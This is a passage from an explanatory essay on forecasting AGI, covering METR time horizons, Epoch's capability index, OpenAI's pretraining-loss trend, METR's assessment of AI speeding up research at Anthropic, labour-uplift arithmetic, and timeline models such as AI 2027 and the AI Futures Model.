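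A year-long horizon would also not amount to AGI, because METR's tasks cover only a few fields and are tidier than most jobs. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with much longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, which is a delay of three years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and ten years if it doubles annually. If the trends are similar everywhere, the fields that are behind would delay AGI by years but not rule it out for this century.

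### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from different benchmarks, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the numbers that best fit the actual scores. Epoch can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and add harder benchmarks as models solve the old ones.

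*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and 149 for o3. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index.

The ECI has no natural zero and no score that marks human ability. If, for illustration, the best score climbs by 14 points a year from o3's 149, it will pass 200 around the end of 2028, but nobody knows whether a model with that score could run a laboratory. The ECI can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. To get a date for AGI, a forecaster must first convert the score into another measure, such as a time horizon, and the conversion adds errors.

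Progress on the index sped up in 2024, when the yearly gain roughly doubled. Epoch AI dates the change to about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at the same time, so the cause is hard to isolate. One of the four capability measures Epoch examined showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies may not have been training models for such restricted conditions. If so, some of the acceleration on the other measures reflects what companies chose to train for, and general ability improved less than the scores did.

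A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier pace that year, then doubled it in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. Nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. A new training method would raise the pace once, whereas an intelligence explosion would have to raise it repeatedly. Each company has had only one such change, so the public scores fit both explanations.

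### Pretraining loss

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen. If it gives the correct next piece a probability of 50%, its loss on that piece is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 60%, the loss is 0.51. The pretraining loss is the average over many pieces, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

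In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He wants AI companies to adopt loss, a measure of prediction error, as a shared measure of progress. One advantage of loss is that it doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do. He published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of their training.

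*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct piece of text grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because each further increase in computation should reduce the loss by less. METR later widened the estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend, as the Swedish news site Techkoll explains in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

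Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also began dividing text into longer pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change would have hidden some of the progress at that point. The change would not explain the steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed the division again.

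In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a simpler explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply everything it had learned, using more computing power than it had before. This would explain the kink in the curve without any contribution from AI systems doing research. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

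OpenAI's figures fit this account well. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 more than a year later. If the recent fall makes up for lost time, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either the slow rate or the fast one. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate but less than a third of the fast one.

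Anthropic's data should help to separate the explanations, since Anthropic had no such gap to make up. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR's researchers found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. So catching up probably explains a good part of OpenAI's sudden change, though perhaps not all of it. The two companies' losses can't be compared directly because they used different test data.

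Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. For example, Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the ECI.

A research note that METR published on 5 December uses a similar idea to explain why the loss series breaks trend in 2026 while the ECI and METR's own capability index do not. The note suggests that a model's results depend both on how well it predicts each piece of text and on how well it uses many pieces in a row, as when it reasons at length. According to Techkoll, the researchers think the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI mainly improved the use of long reasoning, which raised benchmark scores but did not affect the loss. If more of the gains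 since then have come from better prediction, the loss could drop steeply while the scores keep rising at about the same rate.

METR describes such notes as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and this one offers only a hypothesis, though it fits all three series. If the hypothesis is right, a sevenfold change in the loss trend means that OpenAI is again making gains from a source of progress that had almost stopped yielding them, not that AI is now improving seven times faster. That would make a general stall in the next few years less likely.

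### Work that is hard to check

AI learns fastest on tasks whose answers a program can mark, and METR's original tasks, like those in many benchmarks, are of this kind. Much intellectual work is harder to judge. Someone who chooses a research direction may wait years to learn whether it was a good choice, and even then experts may disagree.

In one exercise in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports both results. The best models can therefore do a week of programming but can't reliably tell a good argument from a bad one, and AGI would require both abilities.

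There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Earlier METR studies found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.

One interpretation of the gap is that judgement is also improving, but from a lower level, and will pass the human standard some years after programming does. Newsroom America reports that METR now places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. In Faisal's report, however, no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work, so the improvement has not gone far. The similar growth rates that METR found in different fields also support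 this interpretation.

On the other reading, progress on tasks a computer can mark is weak evidence of progress on other tasks, because companies have trained models intensively on the first kind. Naam (2026) argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that horizons (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) are 33 times as long when inferred from benchmark scores as in OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he infers a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also finds that the internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict.

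Naam's ratios are less reliable than the internal figures behind them. He derived the 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores into METR horizons, rather than measuring it directly. Employees may also give the models unusually awkward tasks, and some that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But his main point still holds, because OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

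The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said that understanding the results will take much more work. His caution seems right, because a year of change on a few exercises is too little to establish a trend in models' judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects such trends to remain hard to establish because people must grade each attempt and don't always agree, which also makes the tasks hard to train on.

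Even the pessimistic figures allow for a great deal of progress in fifty years. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes must double 13.3 times to reach a working year. It would get there in 2034 if it doubled every seven months, in 2040 if it doubled every year, and in 2066 if it doubled every three years. It would fail to get there within fifty years only if each doubling took more than about three years and nine months on average, or if progress on such work stopped altogether. Naam's comparison of June with October covers too short a time to show which rate is closest.

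## Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast as before in late 2025, but public scores can't show why. If AI now does a useful share of the research that produces better AI, the feedback loop that Good imagined has begun, at least weakly. Finding out requires measuring how much AI speeds up the people who build it, known as labour uplift, and how much of that speedup translates into faster model improvement.

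### Timing developers with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure labour uplift is to randomise when people may use AI. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR did this in early 2025 and described the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Most were expected to take no more than a few hours. METR randomly chose whether developers could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

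The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The sample was only sixteen people working on code they knew very well, and the models they used are now obsolete, so the size of the slowdown has little bearing on 2026. Their misjudgement of their own speed is more worrying, because much of the later evidence about how much AI speeds up work comes from asking people how much faster they feel.

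METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that the method had become unreliable and that the raw figures probably understated the speed-up. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. This left the trial with tasks on which AI made less difference. The slowdown of early 2025 had probably ended, but METR couldn't tell from the trial how large the speed-up had become.

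### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Faster programming doesn't guarantee faster progress, because a company may still have to wait for experiments or may pursue bad ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of a whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

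*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, but didn't ask to try the models and wasn't offered the chance. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Launch dates alone give a distorted picture of the pace of progress, because a company can use a model in its research for months before releasing it, or never release it at all.

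The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

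When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason, according to METR, is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make a comparison with their models misleading.

Based on all the evidence, including some they could not publish, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as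 fast.

AI still contributes mostly by helping human researchers. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Working alone, AI could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training models, but researchers saw early hints that this was starting to change.

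Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In its public report in August, it described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and judged this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. This agreement only modestly supports the estimate, because both organisations used the same internal data.

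Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did not want to help other developers go faster. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not METR's main reasons for attributing it to AI. Even with the full data, METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

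The circumstances also call for some caution. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive had also just urged the industry to slow down. A reputation for rapid progress could help sell the shares, and evidence of danger could strengthen the case for slowing down. However, METR chose its own methods, and its conclusion was slightly bolder than what Anthropic had told the public in August.

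### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Researchers' labour is only one of several inputs to progress, so doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the labour uplift implied by METR's estimate. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

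Cotra starts with effective compute, the product of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve the algorithms. If training computation grows no faster than before, the algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to account for the whole acceleration. She estimates the factor at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

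Industry-wide growth rates from Crox's review of Cotra's older forecast illustrate this. Each year, training computation grew 3.6-fold, or 1.85 doublings, and algorithms became three times as efficient, or 1.58 doublings, for a total of 3.43 doublings of effective compute. Doubling that pace would take 6.87 doublings a year. If computation still supplied 1.85 of them, algorithms would have to supply 5.02, about 3.2 times as many as before.

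For the next step, Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally in research. In symbols,

research effort = labour^½ × experiments^½.

If the computing power available for experiments follows its past trend, labour must grow by the square of the desired increase in research effort. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

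The table applies both steps to several possible speed-ups, using Crox's growth rates. It assumes that AI causes the whole of each speed-up.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old rate | 1.7 times | 2.7 |
| 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 |
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 10 |
| 3 times | 5.3 times | 28 |

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Growth in staff and computing power made up for this at the old pace but isn't enough at the new one, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to hold progress at double speed. Cotra concludes that after several months of faster progress, the uplift must be above her initial range of four to nine. She suggests about ten but calls this very uncertain.

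A tenfold uplift in this sense is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people rarely achieve ten times as much as one. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, doing everything faster, including reading, thinking and talking.

The calculation depends heavily on its starting point. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and the corresponding uplifts in the table are 2.7 and 28. The result depends just as much on the assumption about experiments. If thinking and experiments were complements with an elasticity of one half, extra labour could at most double total research effort, by the earlier arithmetic on bottlenecks, so no labour uplift could make algorithms improve 3.2 times as fast. If AI did double Anthropic's pace by helping its researchers, then thinking must substitute for experiments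 more easily than an elasticity of one half implies.

### What staff report

Cotra's figure is close to estimates from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their work. The average in October was about twelve. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

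The polls and Cotra's calculation measure different things. Someone may finish twelve times as many pieces of work without producing twelve times as much value, because the extra pieces are often less important. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If the same ratio applied at Anthropic, twelve times the speed would mean roughly six to eight times the value. The respondents also thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Although the trial involved different people, the contrast is a reason to discount such answers.

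METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on its staff's opinions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey added little support for it.

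In that case, Anthropic was using staff opinion to show that its AI could not do much, while the October polls suggested the opposite. The criticism applies equally to both. An emoji poll is even cruder than the February survey, and the people who vote may be the most enthusiastic users.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier company figure. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic valued having its AI the same as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it. The article considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

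### What the volume of code implies

Measures of output depend less on memory than estimates of speed do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's contributors added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, tried to estimate the real gain. He presented the result as his own opinion and noted that some colleagues disagreed.

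Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as planning and interpreting results. In his simplest model, the value of their work is the square root of the code they produce multiplied by the square root of the other work they do. If code increases eightfold and the other work doesn't change, value increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

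The estimated overall productivity gain hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of one half, researchers would spend less time on coding as it became easier. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the time saved would make researchers about 2.7 times as productive overall. With an elasticity of two, they would spend more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour would explain the same eightfold rise, and they would be 2.9 times as productive overall.

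Kwa's result depends more on the quality of the code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagreed, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that much of it might be of little use. If half of it is worthless, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and he noted that help with work other than coding would raise it.

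His estimate applies to the spring and Cotra's to October, so both could be right if the uplift quadrupled in about five months. That looks too fast given the trend in code. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Two more quarters of growth at the latest rate would bring it to about 15 times. If the uplift from code is the square root of the increase in output, that would give an uplift of just under 4, and a tenfold uplift from code alone would require a hundredfold increase in output.

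A tenfold uplift by October therefore requires AI to help much more with other parts of research, such as choosing and interpreting experiments. That is possible, but models have done worst at this kind of judgement on METR's other tests. An uplift of three to six fits the volume of code better and, according to the table, would make overall progress about 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. Those figures are within the range METR considered plausible, but below its central estimate.

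### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its older Opus models, and a larger model usually scores higher even if research hasn't sped up. One big release can therefore look like a new trend. Todd made this point in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), written in the spring, when Mythos was a single data point. He also thought the labour uplift at the time was too small to explain the jump.

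The unreleased models have since weakened this objection. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress afterwards, but that the unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A combination of a jump and faster progress also remains possible. A LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. METR's argument against a jump alone doesn't rule out this combination. By the method in the table, progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate would require a labour uplift of under six instead of ten.

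If Anthropic turned to large-scale reinforcement learning late, as nostalgebraist suspects, that could produce the same pattern. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 brought both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. As nostalgebraist points out, nobody attributed that acceleration to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. METR partly allows for this by accepting that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It believes AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't rule out late adoption of a known method as the explanation.

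METR is clearest about computation, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This removes the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic just spent more. It doesn't fully settle Cotra's calculation, which also requires that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before.

Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. A company can raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests, and the 1.4 estimate shows how much the result depends on which models METR compares. METR acknowledges that its evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers and that models score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. The internal records from OpenAI and Google that Naam collected show models managing only short tasks in everyday use, which also suggests that gains on tests can be much larger than gains at work.

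The trend also rests on few models. Two of the unreleased ones have the same dates as public models, and dprkay suspects they are earlier or later versions of the same systems, in which case they add little independent information. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. METR mentions the slow period as a possible source of error, but the published interval doesn't account for either problem.

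None of these explanations easily accounts for the whole change, since the estimate stays above 1 in every version of the analysis METR reports. Several of them together could reduce the part due to AI from 1.7 to perhaps 1.2 or 1.3, which would leave Anthropic with only a weak feedback loop.

### From one speed-up to an explosion

An intelligence explosion would have to raise the pace of AI progress repeatedly, not just double it once. To judge how likely that is, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links in *Updates from METR report*: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the assessment shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. His view of the second link changes only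 a little. A doubling of progress is evidence against the strictest claims that experiments limit research, but a shortage of computing power could still start to matter later. He raises his estimate of the third link slightly, because part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made gains easier to find.

Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it another way. If the explanation is that ordinary research produced more progress than expected, the third link is stronger than it looked, which makes an intelligence explosion more likely once AI does supply the labour.

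Anthropic's data allow a rough estimate of how close the loop is to sustaining itself. On METR's trend, as dprkay reads it, the AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year. If labour uplift went from nothing to tenfold over those 29 points, each point made researchers about 8% more productive. That would be just above the threshold Cunningham and colleagues give for a self-sustaining loop if the returns parameter is 2.1 (7% a point), and well below it if the parameter is 1 (15% a point). If experiments carry half the weight, as Cotra assumes, each point raises total research effort by only about 4%, which is below both thresholds.

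This estimate could be too high or too low. AI was already helping researchers before October 2025, which would lower the 8%. But if most of the uplift came in the last few months, the current figure is higher than the average for the year. Each further point may also be worth more as AI takes over the last tasks that slow people down. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

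Records from one company can't settle the question, even without redactions. Anthropic kept hiring people and adding computing power throughout the period, so its data can't show whether progress would keep accelerating on AI labour alone. It could also learn from its competitors' discoveries, which would make its own research look more productive than it was. METR examined Anthropic during a year in which its models were improving unusually fast, so the same study at another company might well have found less.

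Davidson regards the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. In Nielsen's terms, it raises p(A) more than p(B given A). If the pace doubled again while computing power grew no faster than before, that would be much better evidence for an explosion, because the late arrival of a training method or a larger family of models can explain one acceleration more easily than two.

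## Models that turn the evidence into dates

To get a date from Davidson's feedback loop, a forecaster has to put a number on each of its three links, add projections of hardware and staff, and simulate the loop forward. Researchers have built several such models since 2023. They differ mainly in how they estimate the progress AI still has to make.

### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

In her biological anchors model, Cotra assumed that algorithms improve at a set rate, however capable AI becomes. In 2023 Davidson also used the brain to estimate how much computation AGI requires, but he assumed that AI speeds up the research that improves it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post that accompanied his report, discusses whether human-level AI will arrive without warning or many years after systems that are nearly as capable.

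The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains Davidson's model while introducing a later one. Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate the first 20%. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks and total research effort rises. That effort makes algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns, and better algorithms raise effective compute further. If full automation takes a thousand times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, then going from 20% to full automation takes three years, or less once AI's contribution to research speeds up that growth.

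Epoch AI's GATE uses the same kind of compute requirement and the same division into tasks. It also models the whole economy, with investment in AI responding to the returns from automating work, so it projects spending and economic growth over time as well as a date for AGI.

Davidson's model gave AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings. With newer growth rates, Davidson's model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, a bigger change than the original six-year gap between the two models. Both models depend on a comparison with the brain that is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. They also simulate what happens after AI has automated research, but their makers don't claim that they do this well.

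### The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trend extrapolations for their *AI 2027* scenario. One version of the timelines model behind it used METR's time horizons as its benchmark instead of the brain. They chose the horizon they thought a "superhuman coder" would need and calculated when AI would reach it. A superhuman coder would be as useful to an AI company as making every programmer as good as its best one and 30 times as fast, then having 30 copies of each. With median settings, the model gave September 2028 if the horizon grew exponentially, and January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last.

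In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this second, superexponential curve. In the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many take only 4/0.1, or 40, months in total. Any starting horizon therefore becomes infinite within 40 months, so the shape of the curve produces an early date almost regardless of what AI can do today. Titotal also objected that METR had measured too few models to justify such a curve, and that the result depended on other settings chosen by judgment alone.

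The theoretical argument for the curve is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. This is a good argument for an eventual bend, but it doesn't show that the bend starts at horizons of hours instead of decades. METR's first data also fitted an exponential better than a curve that reaches infinity. Titotal was right that the evidence could not support the curve, although the evidence could not rule it out either.

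In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model and acknowledged errors in the old one, which had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, as though ideas never got harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it reached the superhuman coder level. Correcting the effect of automation delayed the forecast by about two years. Three other changes added a year each: slower expected growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power needed for experiments, and revised parameters. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

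### Inside the AI Futures Model

The new model tracks effective compute. Research raises it by making software more efficient, and the model measures research effort as

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Experiment throughput is the number of experiments a company can program and run. It depends on coding labour, from people and AI together, and on computing power. Faster coding helps less and less once the company runs short of computing power. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

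The first milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which also has the research taste of the best human. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) comes later, and its date is less reliable because the AI Futures Project estimates only very roughly how skill at AI research translates into general ability.

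In suitable units, software efficiency S grows at the rate

(1/S) dS/dt = research effort × S^(−β).

Here β measures how fast research gets harder, and it equals 1/r, where r is the returns parameter from the theory of self-improvement. Suppose research taste doubles m times each time software efficiency doubles, while coding and hardware stay fixed. If m is greater than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so better taste alone did not produce an explosion. But successive doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations.

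The computer runs the model many times, each time with different plausible parameter values, and records when AI passes each milestone. The resulting dates form a probability distribution for each milestone. Some parameters come mainly from data, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

| Parameter | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Past computing power and staff | Data, though their future growth is a projection |
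| Present doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements, adjusted by judgement |
| Time horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement |
| Whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier | Judgement, with a theoretical argument |
| How much AI speeds up coding now | Judgement, from surveys and trials that disagree |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Inferred from how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures |

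### How far one parameter moves the date

The fourth parameter in the table can affect the forecast date more than all the measurements do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model doesn't distinguish coding from research taste, and it doesn't forecast what happens after AI has automated research. In December 2025, Kokotajlo made a smaller change, replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one and leaving everything else the same. This delayed his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

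The AI Futures Project therefore looked for another way to set the threshold. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They also published a simple version that anyone can work through by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift of an automated coder and D is the doubling time in months, the wait is

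D × log₂((V − 1)/(U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The extra help from AI (the uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the uplift reaches the threshold in May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives the other dates below.

| Setting changed | Automated coder arrives |
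|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | Early 2030 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters least here, though nobody can measure it yet. Present uplift matters more, and the evidence on it was poor. METR's second trial had suggested 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to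 colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Plausible changes to the simple formula can shift its date for the automated coder by a year or two, but pushing that date beyond 2076 would take a doubling time of almost twelve years. This makes the formula a steadier guide than the time-horizon version, provided that uplift keeps growing exponentially.

### The forecasts of April and August

The AI Futures Project's members adjust the model's results for things it leaves out, so each of them publishes a separate forecast.

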